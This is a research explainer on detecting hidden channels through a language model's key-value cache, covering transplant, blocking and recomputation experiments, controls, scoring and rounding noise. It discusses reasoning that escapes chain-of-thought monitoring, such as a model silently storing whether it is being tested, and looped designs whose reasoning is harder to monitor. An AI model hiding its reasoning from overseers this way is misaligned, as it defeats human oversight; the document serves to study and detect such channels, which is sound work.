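# Testing for hidden channels between tokens by intervening on the key-value cache

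## How information passes from one token to the next

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. Many models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer, and people who oversee these models read it to find out how a model reached its answer. But at every token the network also stores a large set of numbers in the key-value cache, and it uses them to compute every later token. A model could therefore work out an intermediate result, store it in the cache and use it twenty tokens later without ever writing it down. Researchers test for this by intervening on the cache. They recompute it, block parts of it, swap parts of it between two runs or edit it, and then check whether the later text changes. Interpreting the result requires knowing what a cache can and cannot contain, which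 depends on how the network works.

### Residual stream, attention and cache

Most current language models are decoder-only transformers. Such a network looks up a vector for each token, a list of perhaps a few thousand numbers, and sends it through a stack of layers. Each layer reads the vector and adds something to it. This running total is called the residual stream, and each position in the token sequence has its own. After the last layer, the network turns the residual stream at the newest position into a probability for each token in the vocabulary. A sampling step picks one token, which becomes the input at the next position.

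A layer has two parts. The feed-forward block works on one position at a time and moves nothing sideways. Attention does all the moving. In each attention head (a layer has several, working side by side) three learned matrices turn the residual stream at position $j$ into three shorter vectors: a query $q_j$, a key $k_j$ and a value $v_j$. The head's output at position $t$ is then

$$o_t=\sum_{j=1}^{t}\alpha_{tj}\,v_j,\qquad \alpha_{tj}=\frac{\exp(q_t\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{i=1}^{t}\exp(q_t\cdot k_i/\sqrt{d})}$$

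where $d$ is the length of a key. The better the query at $t$ matches the key at $j$, the larger the weight $\alpha_{tj}$, and the more of $v_j$ ends up in the residual stream at $t$. The sum stops at $t$, so no position ever receives anything from a later one. Most current models also rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on the position, so that the match reflects how far apart two tokens are. They leave the values alone.

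The formula uses only the query of position $t$, but the keys and values of every position up to $t$. *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) gives this as the reason software keeps old keys and values and can discard old queries. The stored keys and values, for all layers and all past positions, are the cache. Keeping a cache uses more memory but reduces computation. With $N$ layers and $t$ tokens so far, a new token takes on the order of $Nt^2$ operations without a cache and $Nt$ with one, according to *Context Compaction for World Models* (2026).

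A position can influence later text in two ways. The first is through the token that the model emits there, which anyone can read. The second is through the keys and values at that position, which later positions attend to directly at each layer and which do not appear in the text.

### The text fixes the cache

In an ordinary transformer, the model's weights and the tokens up to position $t$ determine every key and value up to position $t$. The proof is by induction over the layers. The cache therefore cannot hold any information beyond what follows from the weights and those tokens.

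The token at position $p$ is $x_p$, and the residual stream there after layer $\ell$ is $h_p^{(\ell)}$. The residual stream starts as $h_p^{(0)}$, the embedding that the network looks up for $x_p$.

- **Before the first layer:** $h_p^{(0)}$ depends only on $x_p$ and, in some designs, on the number $p$.
- **From one layer to the next:** suppose that $h_p^{(\ell-1)}$ depends only on $x_1,\dots,x_p$, for every $p$. Layer $\ell$ computes its queries, keys and values at $p$ from $h_p^{(\ell-1)}$ and the number $p$. Attention at $p$ combines keys and values from positions $j\le p$, each of which depends only on $x_1,\dots,x_j$. The feed-forward block then adds a function of the result. So $h_p^{(\ell)}$ also depends only on $x_1,\dots,x_p$.

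That covers every layer, including all its keys and values. The only random step is sampling a token, and the sampled token then becomes part of the text.

In *Knowledge Packs*, Pustovit (2026) gives a short version of this proof and tests it on 700 questions. Pustovit computed caches for background passages in advance, loaded them in place of the passages, and compared the answers with those the same model gave when the passages were in its prompt. For both models tested, each with 8 billion parameters, the outputs were identical every time. The tokens do have to be the same, and leaving out the formatting markers that a chat model expects around a message lowered accuracy by about six percentage points.

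Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a more direct check in *The Residual Stream Is All You Need*. Six models of up to 4 billion parameters each generated 30 tokens with the cache, then generated them again with the whole sequence fed in from scratch at every step. All 30 tokens matched in all six models. Thirty tokens is a short run, but the conclusion rests mostly on the algebra. The paper also proposes storing a single residual vector per token and rebuilding the keys and values of every layer from it. This is hard because each layer makes its keys from the residual stream that enters that layer. To rebuild the keys of layer 20 from an earlier layer's vector, the model has to run every layer in between, including attention to all the other positions.

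Re-encoding means running text through a model again to compute a fresh cache. If the text and the model are the same, this changes nothing and cannot clear out a secret memory, because the whole prefix (all the tokens so far, including the prompt) determines the contents of any cache the model builds by reading text. But an experimenter who edits stored values can create a state that no text produces, as Pustovit points out.

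Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, base their account of machine reasoning on this fact. They compare the model to a person at a whiteboard whose memory resets every ten seconds and who can add one word before each reset, so that only the board persists. The comparison accurately describes what information persists, and it leaves room for calculations that never reach the board, but it understates the role of the cache. When a transformer rereads the board, it recomputes exactly the same internal states at every earlier word, and later positions can use those states. A closer comparison might be a person who rereads each word and again has every thought that went into writing it.

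The converse is also nearly true. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove that two different prompts lead to different hidden states at the last token, except under weight settings that have probability zero. They ran billions of comparisons on six models and found no collisions. They also built an algorithm that recovers the text from the hidden states at one layer. At each position in order, it tries vocabulary items until one reproduces the observed state. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) notes that the conditions of the proof hold for GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. The theorem covers hidden states, not keys and values directly, and coarse rounding of the numbers could produce collisions. For practical purposes, though, a prefix and its cache hold the same information.

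### What can still be hidden

The text is still not a record of the computation, because a prefix can fix a result without stating it. Suppose a prompt asks for 47 × 38 + 12, and the model writes "Let me work this out carefully" before it answers 1,798. The prompt fixes the product, 1,786, but the words in between do not state it. The model may have computed 1,786 at the word "work", stored it in the keys and values there, and read it back when it answered. Or it may have stored nothing useful and done the whole calculation at the last position, straight from the prompt, which is called re-derivation. Someone who reads only the text cannot tell which happened.

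A hidden inter-position channel is a path by which a result computed at one position reaches a later token through the cache, while the visible tokens in between do not state that result. If the model had written "47 × 38 = 1,786", the result would not be hidden, even if a later token used the stored value. The later token must also depend on the stored value, so finding 1,786 in the cache at "work" is not enough. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) found this dependence for values stored at meaningless filler dots. Encoded reasoning differs because it travels through the emitted tokens, whose wording carries a message that readers do not recognise.

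The channel is hidden only from someone who reads the tokens. This hardly matters in the arithmetic case, because anyone with the prompt and a calculator can get 1,786. It matters much more if the stored result is, for example, the model's own estimate of whether it is in a test, which no reader could work out from the prompt even though the prompt and the weights determine it.

### How much a cache entry can carry

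A token can hold far less information than the key-value cache entry at the same position. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of 129,000 conveys at most $\log_2 129{,}000$ bits, about 17, and doubling the vocabulary would add only one more. Gemma 3-4B, a small open model from Google, has 34 layers with 4 key-value heads each, and every key and value is 256 numbers long. Qasim and colleagues count 2 × 34 × 4 × 256 = 69,632 numbers per position, or 136 kilobytes. In raw storage, that is room for about 65,000 times as many bits as a token can convey. The smallest entry among their six models has 6,144 numbers.

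Kuang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *KV-PRM*, offer a proof that the cache carries more information than text. They assume that a hidden vector of length $d$ combines $d$ independent features, each absent, positive or negative, which allows $3^d$ different vectors. They conclude that a cache carries at least on the order of $d/\log|\mathcal V|$ times as much information per position as text, where $|\mathcal V|$ is the vocabulary size.

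This appears to contradict the induction proof, but the $3^d$ counts vectors that a cache could hold in principle, and a model that reads text reaches only a tiny fraction of them. If the tokens determine the cache, sequences of $t$ tokens can produce at most $|\mathcal V|^t$ different caches, however many numbers each one contains. Distinguishing them takes at most $t\log_2|\mathcal V|$ bits, which is what the text can carry. The training procedure in *KV-PRM*, for example, produces each cache by running the model over the text of a solution.

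The cache does make information easier to access. Kuang and colleagues trained a small add-on to judge whether a line of reasoning is on track. It reads the existing cache through one extra token, whereas the usual kind of judge rereads the full text. The add-on matched the text-based judges while using up to 5,000 times less computation for scoring. Both kinds of judge had the same information, but the model had already done most of the processing for the add-on.

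Shannon's classical theory of information cannot express this difference, because in it processing never adds information. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) measures information relative to an observer with limited computing power, and under this definition computation can create information. For example, an observer that can only compute weighted sums gets little information about the product from the digits of 47 and 38, but can get the exact answer from a vector that contains 1,786. A later position in the same network is also a limited observer, because it has a fixed number of layers, so the cache gives it more usable information than the text does.

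### Pre-caching and breadcrumbs

An older question is whether ordinary training leads a model to store results for later. In *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) compare two explanations. Under "pre-caching", the model computes something at one position that doesn't help predict the next token but helps at later positions. Under "breadcrumbs", it computes only what helps predict the next token, and the same features happen to be useful later. To distinguish between them, they trained "myopic" models by removing the part of the training signal through which errors at later positions adjust the computation at earlier ones. The performance gap between a myopic model and a normal one then measures how much pre-caching helps.

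On a toy task, a two-layer network performed well only when it was trained to compute information for later tokens. The network received random numbers $x_n$ and sometimes had to output the sum of $\sin(10x)$ over the previous ten. The correlation between $x$ and $\sin(10x)$ is practically zero, so a linear readout gets nothing from the raw input. After the first layer, however, a linear readout could recover the sine of the current number, even though that position did not need it yet. When the network needed the sum 30% of the time, normal training reached an error of 0.003. Myopic training, which ignores how the computation at one position affects errors at later ones, reached 1.03, hardly better than the 1.26 for always answering zero.

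On ordinary text the effect was small. A GPT-2-sized model reached a loss of 3.28 with normal training and 3.40 with myopic training, compared with 5.33 for a model with no access to earlier positions, so most of the benefit of looking back came from breadcrumbs. But the gap between normal and myopic training widened with model size, up to the largest model in the study, at 2.8 billion parameters. Wu and colleagues also found signs that pre-caching lets a model compute on filler tokens when it multiplies.

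These models are small by 2026 standards and were trained on snippets of 64 tokens, and the figures are mainly of historical interest. The distinction still helps with interpreting later experiments. Either mechanism can supply information to a hidden channel. Intervening on the cache can show that the computation at a later token depends on a stored result, but not why the model learned to store it.

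### How deep a hidden calculation can go

The order of the layers limits what the cache can pass between tokens. Layer 20 at a later position reads the keys and values that layer 20 computed at earlier positions from the output of the first 19 layers. A result that first appears in the output of layer 20 is therefore available to later positions through the cache only from layer 21 onwards.

Suppose a task takes 100 steps, each step needs the result of the one before, and a layer can do one step. A model with 34 layers cannot finish the task through the cache, no matter how many positions it has. More positions let it do more work in parallel, such as computing ten separate products at once. Unlike a cache entry, an emitted token enters the next position at the first layer, so the model can use all of its layers on it again.

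*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) defines opaque serial depth as the length of the longest chain of dependent elementary operations, such as additions and multiplications, that a model can run between two points where a person can read what it is doing. In an ordinary transformer, those points are the tokens. Strictly, the depth is measured on the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that computes the same function as the network. Nobody knows how to find that circuit in general, so the paper reports upper bounds.

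For Google's Gemma 3 family, the bounds range from 4,490 for the 1-billion-parameter model to 11,662 for the 27-billion-parameter model. The formula for the smallest model is $4370+8\log_2 T$, where $T$ is the number of tokens, so filling its whole context of 32,768 tokens adds only 120 serial operations to a depth of 4,370.

Much hangs on what counts as readable, and Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, try to pin that down. They accept tokens whose meaning comes from training on human-made text and similar material. They reject continuous vectors and newly invented symbols. For a standard transformer with $N$ layers, width $d$ and $S$ tokens of context they arrive at roughly

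$$N\,(4\lceil\log_2 d\rceil+\lceil\log_2 S\rceil+17)$$

which again grows in proportion to the layers and barely at all with the text. They count operations somewhat differently, so their figures do not line up with the Gemma ones above. No open model that reasons in text exceeds 17,000 on their count. Both measures are ceilings, and neither shows how much of the available depth a model uses. On the definition of Sheffield and colleagues a token also counts as readable even if further training has made the chain of thought hard to follow.

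### When cache entries flow back down

The ceiling on depth depends on the rule that cached results never move to a lower layer. Latent reasoning models break this rule by feeding a hidden state back into the first layer in place of a token. For these models, Brown-Cohen and colleagues multiply the depth of one pass by the number of such steps, provided that nobody can interpret the hidden states passed between steps.

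Some recurrent designs use the cache to pass the results of later computation on one token to an earlier step of computation on the next. In *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 3.5 billion parameters that runs one block of layers repeatedly, for example 32 times, before it emits a token. Normally each repetition has its own slot in the cache. To save memory, they let repetitions share slots. With a budget of 16 slots, the 17th repetition overwrites the 1st, the 18th overwrites the 2nd, and so on. In the 1st repetition for the next token, the model then reads from that slot what it computed in the 17th repetition for the previous token.

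Here information has moved from a later repetition to an earlier one. It can then pass through another sixteen repetitions at this token, return to an earlier one at the next, and continue this way for as long as the text lasts, whatever the tokens are. Sheffield and colleagues therefore describe the depth of looped models with this kind of sharing as proportional to the number of tokens. The sharing did not reduce performance. With only four slots, the model scored 5.86 on MT-Bench, a benchmark of chat quality, compared with 5.63 for the standard setup. That result does not show whether the model uses the longer path, because answering chat questions well may not require it.

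Outsiders cannot check whether any leading commercial model has such a path. Sheffield and colleagues cite reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra may loop its layers, and they note that its chain of thought is substantially harder to monitor than that of earlier OpenAI models. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has said that the depth of the company's frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. It is unclear from his statement whether he meant depth per token or depth over a whole answer, which can differ greatly in a model with shared cache slots.

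## Choosing the intervention that answers the question

A model can get a correct answer from what the visible text states, from a hidden channel through the cache, or by re-deriving it at the position where it answers. Each intervention on the cache rules out some of these explanations but not others, so an experimenter has to first decide which explanation to exclude.

### What each explanation predicts

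Suppose that in the recipient run, a model reads "What is the atomic number of zinc plus 20?", followed by ten dots, and must then answer immediately. Zinc has atomic number 30, so the correct answer is 50. The donor run uses the same prompt with zirconium, which has atomic number 40, so the correct answer is 60. The text from "plus 20?" to the last dot is identical in the two runs.

The table shows the recipient's expected answer under each explanation. The dots have no meaning as text, so the column on visible text shows the answer expected if both prompts contained the words "that number is 30" instead of the dots (which would be false in the donor).

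| Intervention | The text in between states the fact | The cache in between supplies it | The model re-derives it from the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recompute the cache from the same text | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Block later positions from everything in between | Wrong, unless the model falls back on the question | Wrong, unless the model falls back on the question | 50 |
| Transplant the entries in between from the donor | 50 | 60 | 50 |
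| Edit those entries to turn 30 into 40 | 60, if the edit reaches the written 30 | 60 | 50 |
| Paraphrase the text in between | 50, if the new wording still states 30 | Usually 50 | 50 |

Recomputing the cache gives 50 in every case because the text determines the cache's contents. Blocking cannot show whether the model used a written result or an unwritten one, since it reads written words through their keys and values too. We can distinguish the two with a transplant, but only if the tokens in between are the same in both texts. If the donor's text said "that number is 40", transplanting its entries would change the answer to 60 even without a hidden channel.

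Paraphrasing is a weak test here because the model computes new cache entries for the replacement tokens. *Reading Between the Dots* reports that filler consisting of a count or the alphabet helped about as much as dots did. Its simplest questions have the same form as this one. An experimenter can therefore replace every visible filler token and leave the hidden calculation in place. Paraphrasing is better suited to finding encoded reasoning, where the wording itself matters. To check whether the model relies on what the text states, an experimenter can change the stated 30 to 40 and see whether the answer becomes 60.

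Re-derivation is a serious alternative explanation for a correct answer. DeepSeek V3, a large open model, answered 54% of these questions correctly with no filler and about 72% with a hundred or more filler tokens (dots). It could therefore have answered most of the questions it gets right without the filler. A correct answer after the filler doesn't show that the model used it.

### Swapping the dots, then cutting off the question

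In every layer, the first intervention replaces the keys and values at the ten dots with the donor's and leaves the question's entries unchanged. The model then has to reprocess any tokens between the dots and the answer, such as the label "Answer:", because their old entries may still hold a 50 computed before the swap.

The second intervention starts again from the unmodified recipient, stops the answer position from attending to the question, and leaves the dots unchanged. This cuts only the direct path, because the dots have already attended to the question and the answer position can still attend to the dots. Abhinandan, Galeotti and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Twice, Look Twice*, made a similar cut in a model that answers questions about images. With the question placed after the image, accuracy fell from 58.8% to 53.2%, while blocking a random text span of the same length lowered it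 by less than one point. They attribute the modest drop to the indirect path that remained.

Together the two interventions can come out in six ways:

| Transplanting the dots gives | Blocked from the question, the model still answers 50 | Blocked from the question, it no longer answers 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | The dots carry all that the answer position needs. | The dots carry what differs between the runs, and the answer position takes something else, such as the 20, from the question. |
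| 50 | The dots and the question can each supply the answer, and the question wins when they conflict. | The answer position re-derives the sum, or reads a result stored within the question. |
| Neither | The dots can supply the answer, but the donor's entries clash with the question or do general damage. | The answer may need both sources. Only the controls can show whether the donor's fact got through. |

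Even if the recipient answers 60, the dots could contain the finished sum, the number 40, or just the name zirconium, which the answer position then looks up. A donor prompt asking for zirconium plus 25 helps identify a finished sum. If the dots hold one, the recipient now answers 65; otherwise it adds its own 20 and answers 60. *SCIT* (Ding, Huang and Yang, 2026), a protocol for testing latent reasoning models, mixes the two runs in a similar way. The recipient's problem starts with 7 red and 8 blue balls and removes 2 red ones, leaving 13. The donor supplies a count of 11 red balls, which makes 19 with the recipient's 8 blue ones. In two small models, donors that shared only the final answer had a much weaker effect, so the transplant was not just copying a finished answer.

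Telling whether the filler tokens carry the number 40 or the name zirconium requires examining their hidden states. *Reading Between the Dots* converts these hidden states into token probabilities. For 85% of the questions that DeepSeek V3 answered correctly, the retrieved number was one of the two most probable numbers.

A transplant can also change the answer by changing which part of the text the model attends to. Wu and Shomali (2026), in *Written as a Record, Read as an Address*, gave Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, short programs such as a = 14, b = 18, c = 20, d = 11, a = b + 1. They replaced the cache entries of the last line with those from a program that had the same values but ended in a = c + 1. The model then answered with c plus one, here 21, in 64% of cases, compared with 1% without the transplant. It never gave that answer when they also hid the line c = 20. So the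 transplanted entries determined which variable the model read, and the number came from the visible text.

If the recipient still answers 50 after the transplant but fails when blocked from the question, it is probably re-deriving the answer. Wu and Shomali found a similar pattern when the last line swapped the values of two variables and the donor started from different values. The model swapped the recipient's own values in 82% of answers and gave the donor's result in 1.3%. The donor's result was still readable from the cache, since the model gave it in 44 to 48% of answers after extra training in which the starting values were hidden, even though the cache was still computed with the weights from before that training.

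But the same pair of outcomes can come from a hidden channel that bypasses the dots. The model has seen everything it needs by the question mark, so it could compute 50 there and store it. Blocking the whole question would then remove the stored result along with the words. Since "plus 20?" is the same in both runs, transplanting only its entries would test for this. Ding and colleagues had a similar problem with models of 8 billion parameters. Transplanting the donor's prompt entries changed the answer almost every time, but transplanting its entries from the latent reasoning steps never did. They could not rule out that the model had finished computing the answer before those steps began.

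When the recipient answers 50 both times, there are probably two working routes. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) measured such a case in a vision-language model, where the answer depended on a "shape" token in the prompt. Blocking only a later colon token from reading it preserved 99.7% of correct answers, and blocking only the tokens in between preserved 90.6%. Blocking all later tokens preserved 25.3%. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, compare this arrangement to an OR gate, where disabling either input alone has no effect. They add that some attention heads perform a function only after an experimenter has disabled the heads that normally perform it. The remedy in the zinc example is to apply both interventions at once, which should make the recipient answer 60 if the dots are a working second route.

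The remaining answers, such as 53, match neither run and can easily outnumber clean swaps. For systems of equations, *Reading Between the Dots* transplanted the filler entries in 409 matched pairs. The answer changed in 35% of cases but became the donor's in only 6%, although the donor's answer rose from 236th to 15th among the most likely next tokens. A corrupted answer therefore doesn't show that the donor's result failed to transfer. The result may have transferred but been overridden because it conflicted with the recipient's question, or the foreign entries may have disrupted the calculation.

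### The order of work

Most of the work comes before the intervention, because without controls none of the outcomes above has a clear meaning.

1. Check that the model can answer both unmodified questions. *Reading Between the Dots* keeps only facts that the model gets right at least three times out of four when asked directly. Ding and colleagues do not interpret swaps at all where accuracy on the plain task is below 80%, which excluded a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters that scored near chance.

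2. Build matched pairs with equal token lengths. If the tokenizer splits "zirconium" into more pieces than "zinc", every dot in the donor sits at a shifted position, and another element has to take its place. Wu and Shomali use only values that fit in one token, and their code checks that the positions agree. As Heimersheim and Nanda point out, a swap traces only what differs between the prompts. This pair can reveal where the model keeps the fact, but not where it keeps the 20.

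3. Run a no-change control: copy the recipient's own entries out and back in with the same code. Neither the answer nor the probabilities should move.

4. Transplant the dots from an unrelated donor, for example a question about gold plus 35. This may harm the recipient, but it should not favour 60. When Wu and Shomali hid the starting values from their trained models, a matched donor produced its own value about half the time. An unrelated donor, or the recipient's own entries, produced that value in at most 5% of cases.

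5. Run a positive control by transplanting every entry before the answer position, including those of the question. The recipient must now answer 60. If it doesn't, the code is faulty, and a negative result from it is worthless.

6. Transplant only the dots, and separately block the answer position from the question.

7. Score the intervention and the controls in the same way.

### Scoring the result

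The simplest score is how often the answer changes, but an intervention can also change the answer by damaging the model's computation. A stricter score counts how often the recipient gives the donor's answer. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) reports both scores for a latent reasoning model, swapping the residual stream at one position at a time. At the first position, 98.7% of answers changed and 90.1% became the donor's. Two positions later, the figures were 91.0% and 71.5%, so the gap widened from about 9 points to almost 20. At the last position, the swaps had no effect.

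Both counts miss a transplant that makes 60 much likelier without making it the top answer. The change in log-odds picks this up:

$$\Delta=\left[\log\frac{P(60)}{P(50)}\right]_{\text{after}}-\left[\log\frac{P(60)}{P(50)}\right]_{\text{before}}$$

Suppose the unmodified recipient gives 50 a probability of 0.9 and 60 a probability of 0.001, and the transplant changes these to 0.6 and 0.05. The model still answers 50, but the odds of 60 relative to 50 have risen 75-fold, and $\Delta$ is 4.3.

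Suppose an unrelated donor leaves the probability of 60 at 0.001 and cuts that of 50 to 0.01. Then $\Delta$ is 4.5, which is even higher, although the probability of 60 hasn't changed. Heimersheim and Nanda trust this score more than the alternatives, but they warn of this false positive and advise checking the log-probability of each answer separately.

The rank of the donor's answer is easy to understand, and it is useful when recipients rarely switch to that answer. For questions like the one about zinc, with 100 dots, *Reading Between the Dots* found that a transplant raised the donor's answer from 96th to 11th place, while only 13% of recipients gave it. But a rank changes only when one token overtakes another, so it can hide a large change in probability or exaggerate a small one.

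The choice of score can affect where a result seems to be stored. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) measured how much each position in GPT-2 XL contributed to recalling a fact. The last token of the subject's name looked much more important when scored by probability than by log-odds.

### Two runs with the same first digit

The two prompts in the zinc example differ, but Huang and Liu (2026) give a more minimal case in *When Every Choice Is Correct*, where the prompt stays the same. They asked Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba, to "Pick one integer in the inclusive interval [1, 30]," and it chose 17. When they increased the activation of a single neuron in layer 29 at the last position before the answer, it chose 15.

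The model writes numbers digit by digit, so both runs emitted a 1 first. Huang and Liu switched the edit off before the model processed that 1. From then on, the two runs had the same text and the same weights, but one continued with 7 and the other with 5. The difference had to come from the cache entries at the position before the 1, specifically those in layers 30 to 35, because the edited neuron acts after the attention step of layer 29. Without the edit, the two caches would have been identical.

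The score was the log-odds of 7 against 5 after the 1, which was +0.390 in the unedited run and −0.030 in the edited one. Exchanging all the affected entries made each run reproduce the other's probabilities and answer exactly. This was a positive control, because these entries are the only difference between the runs. Exchanging all of them turns one run into the other by construction, so any other result would have meant a bug. Replacing entries with identical copies, or exchanging those at the previous position, changed nothing.

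Only the partial exchanges provide evidence about where the influence is. Of three pairs of layers, exchanging 32 and 33 had the largest effect, accounting for about 68% of the difference. Within those two layers, exchanging only the values accounted for about 54% of the difference, and exchanging only the keys accounted for about 14%.

The model's answers alone would have been misleading. Putting the edited entries for layers 32 and 33 into the unedited run moved the log-odds from +0.390 to +0.104, and the model still answered 17. The reverse exchange moved them from −0.030 to +0.257, which restored 17. The two shifts are almost equal in size, but only the second changed the answer, because the edited run started much closer to zero. Each of the three pairs of layers could restore 17, but none could produce 15 by itself.

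Huang and Liu picked this prompt because the answer switched, but the prompt is unusual. Its log-odds of 17 against 15 were 0.39, compared with a median of 19.8 across their 18 prompts. With a new wording and a slightly stronger edit, the log-odds of 7 against 5 fell from 10.93 to 10.57, and the answer stayed 17. The stored influence carried over to the new wording but was far too weak to change the answer.

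They had also created the difference they traced. The experiment shows that a later token in this model can depend on cache contents that the text does not reveal. It does not show whether the model uses this neuron for the same purpose when nobody edits it, which Huang and Liu tested. They gave the neuron the activation it has under a different instruction, such as a request to choose every number with equal probability. In each of three Qwen models, this closed less than 2% of the gap between the choices made under the two instructions.

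## Recomputing the cache from the text

For a given model, the text determines the cache, so re-encoding the same tokens with the same model reveals nothing about hidden channels. Recomputing the cache tests for them only if the passage is encoded without its earlier context or by a different model. The unchanged version is still worth running first because the two caches differ slightly on real hardware, and any later effect has to be larger than that difference.

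### Why two caches of the same text differ

Computers round after every addition, so the order in which numbers are added can affect the result. With three significant digits, 1,230 + 4 rounds back to 1,230, and adding another 4 again changes nothing. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,230 + 8 rounds to 1,240. In a model with 8 billion parameters, processing each token takes billions of such additions.

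*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), from Thinking Machines, an AI company that builds its own serving software, traces the variation to batch size. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch changes with the load. The kernels, the small programs that run on the chip, split up a sum differently depending on how much work there is. Many people instead attribute the variation to chips running thousands of operations at once and possibly finishing them in any order. The paper concludes that this is mostly wrong, since the same calculation repeated under the same conditions gives identical bits. *God Does Not Play Dice* (2026) lists hardware and software versions as a separate source of variation.

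Re-encoding changes the order of addition even on an idle machine, because the cache grows one token at a time during generation, while re-encoding reads the whole text at once. For example, a kernel that works in blocks of 32 tokens and handles cached and new tokens separately would use three blocks for 80 cached tokens and two for 48 new ones. If it read all 128 tokens at once, it would use four blocks, and the partial sums would differ.

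Such differences can change the generated text. Thinking Machines gave a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times, always taking the most probable token, and got 80 different completions. The first 102 tokens were identical in all 1,000 runs. After that, 992 completions gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". With kernels that keep the order of addition fixed, all 1,000 completions were identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, these kernels took 42 seconds for a job that normally takes 26.

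Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, measured the noise in three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters by changing only the batch size. The first column of figures gives the typical relative change in the residual stream at the last prompt token, which is the length of the difference between the two vectors divided by the length of one of them.

| Number format | Relative change | First generated token differs | Token 20 differs |
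|---|---|---|---|
| bfloat16 (16 bits, coarse) | 0.5% to 1.3% | 2.1% of texts | 25% |
| float16 (16 bits, finer) | 0.13% to 0.17% | 0.4% | 3.6% |
| float32 (32 bits) | At most about 0.00005% | None | None |

These are not cache entries, but a layer computes its keys and values from the residual stream with little more than a matrix multiplication, so the noise in the keys and values is probably of similar size. As the last column shows, once two runs have emitted different tokens, their caches differ simply because the tokens do. In Khatri's data, the distances fell into two clear groups, below 1% for noise and near 100% where the runs were reading different tokens. An experimenter should therefore feed both runs the same fixed tokens instead of letting the model write the text again.

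In *The Illusion of Equivalence*, Chodavarapu and Xu (2026) compared generation with and without a cache in float16 and found different text in all 31,500 pairs of runs. They attribute this to rounding. Yet the gap between the two sets of predictions was about a hundred times larger than in their follow-up run, where only about 1% of tokens flipped. In one model, the two hidden states were almost unrelated after the first layer. That looks much more like two runs processing different tokens than like rounding, and it is hard to reconcile with the matching outputs in the check by Qasim and colleagues. Their float32 control, in which Chodavarapu and Xu found no changed tokens, is the useful part. If a difference between two caches remains close to its original size in float32, rounding is not the cause. Higher precision does not guarantee identical results, though, because different hardware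 can still round differently (*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, 2025).

### Setting a threshold from repeated runs

The same problem comes up when a customer wants to check that a company really runs the model it advertises. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, collect scores from runs they know to be honest, on several kinds of chip and software, and then flag only what falls outside that range. They judge their detectors at a false alarm rate of 1%. Adapted to caches, the procedure would be:

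1. Fix a few hundred texts and encode each one repeatedly, varying whatever will vary in the real experiment, such as the batch size and whether the model reads the text whole or in pieces.
2. For every layer, and separately for keys and values, compute the relative distance $D=\lVert C'-C\rVert/\lVert C\rVert$ between a repeated cache $C'$ and the reference cache $C$.
3. Take the 99th percentile of $D$ on half of the texts as the threshold, and check on the other half that about 1% exceed it. With only twenty texts, the "99th percentile" is just the largest value.
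4. Do the same for the score that the experiment will use. In the zinc example, that means recording how far the log-odds of 60 against 50 move when nothing changes except the rounding.

The fourth step matters because a tiny change in the cache can flip an answer that was nearly tied with another, while a much larger change may not flip one that had a high probability.

Including every setup that might count as honest makes the test less sensitive. For a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters, Karvonen and colleagues found that one software package deviated about as much as the others would if they compressed the cache to 8-bit numbers, and they excluded that package. Even without it, mixing two types of chip widened the range so much that their standard score missed a small change in how the model samples tokens, though the score detected the change on matched hardware. A laboratory experiment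 should therefore stay on one machine with one software version, which is usually possible. Averaging over several batch sizes may also help, since Khatri found that each one behaves like an independent draw of noise with no consistent direction.

If the same model re-encodes the same text and the distance still exceeds the threshold, some of the original entries did not come from reading that text in the usual way. The likely reasons are a bug, compression or an edit to the cache.

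### Encoding a passage without its context

Suppose a context A comes before a passage B. When the model reads both, every position in B can attend to A, so B's cache entries may hold facts about A that B's words do not state. Re-encoding B alone produces a second cache for the same words. The experimenter then asks the model about A twice, once with each cache of B, and leaves out A's own entries both times. If the model can answer from the first cache but not from the second, the information about A came through B's entries.

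Ikeda, Miyashita and Deguchi (2026), in *KV-Repurpose*, encountered a case of this while building a system that stores a document's cache once and reuses it after different prompts. For each of 100 common family names, 50 American and 50 Japanese, they encoded a prompt containing "My name is" and the name, then a document, then the request "Here please remind my name. Then please say my name after [Answer]." They kept only the document's segment of the cache and loaded it into a new prompt that didn't include the name. They then asked a question about the document and again requested the name.

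The correct name appeared in at least one of three attempts for 35 of the 100 names. Because a single success was enough for a name to count, the success rate per attempt could be anywhere from 12% to 35%. The control used caches built from the same prompt without the opening sentence, and no name leaked.

Ikeda and colleagues describe the stored segment as the document only, but the cache may also have included the first request for the name. The system caches whatever is between two markers, and in the prompt as printed, that request comes before the closing marker. The model would be most likely to look up the name at the positions of the request. The control contained the same request, so the name must still have come from the earlier context. But if the request was cached, the result is weaker evidence about what a model stores when it isn't asked to remember anything. In ordinary use,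 the name's own entries are still in the cache, so the model may never need the copy in the document's entries.

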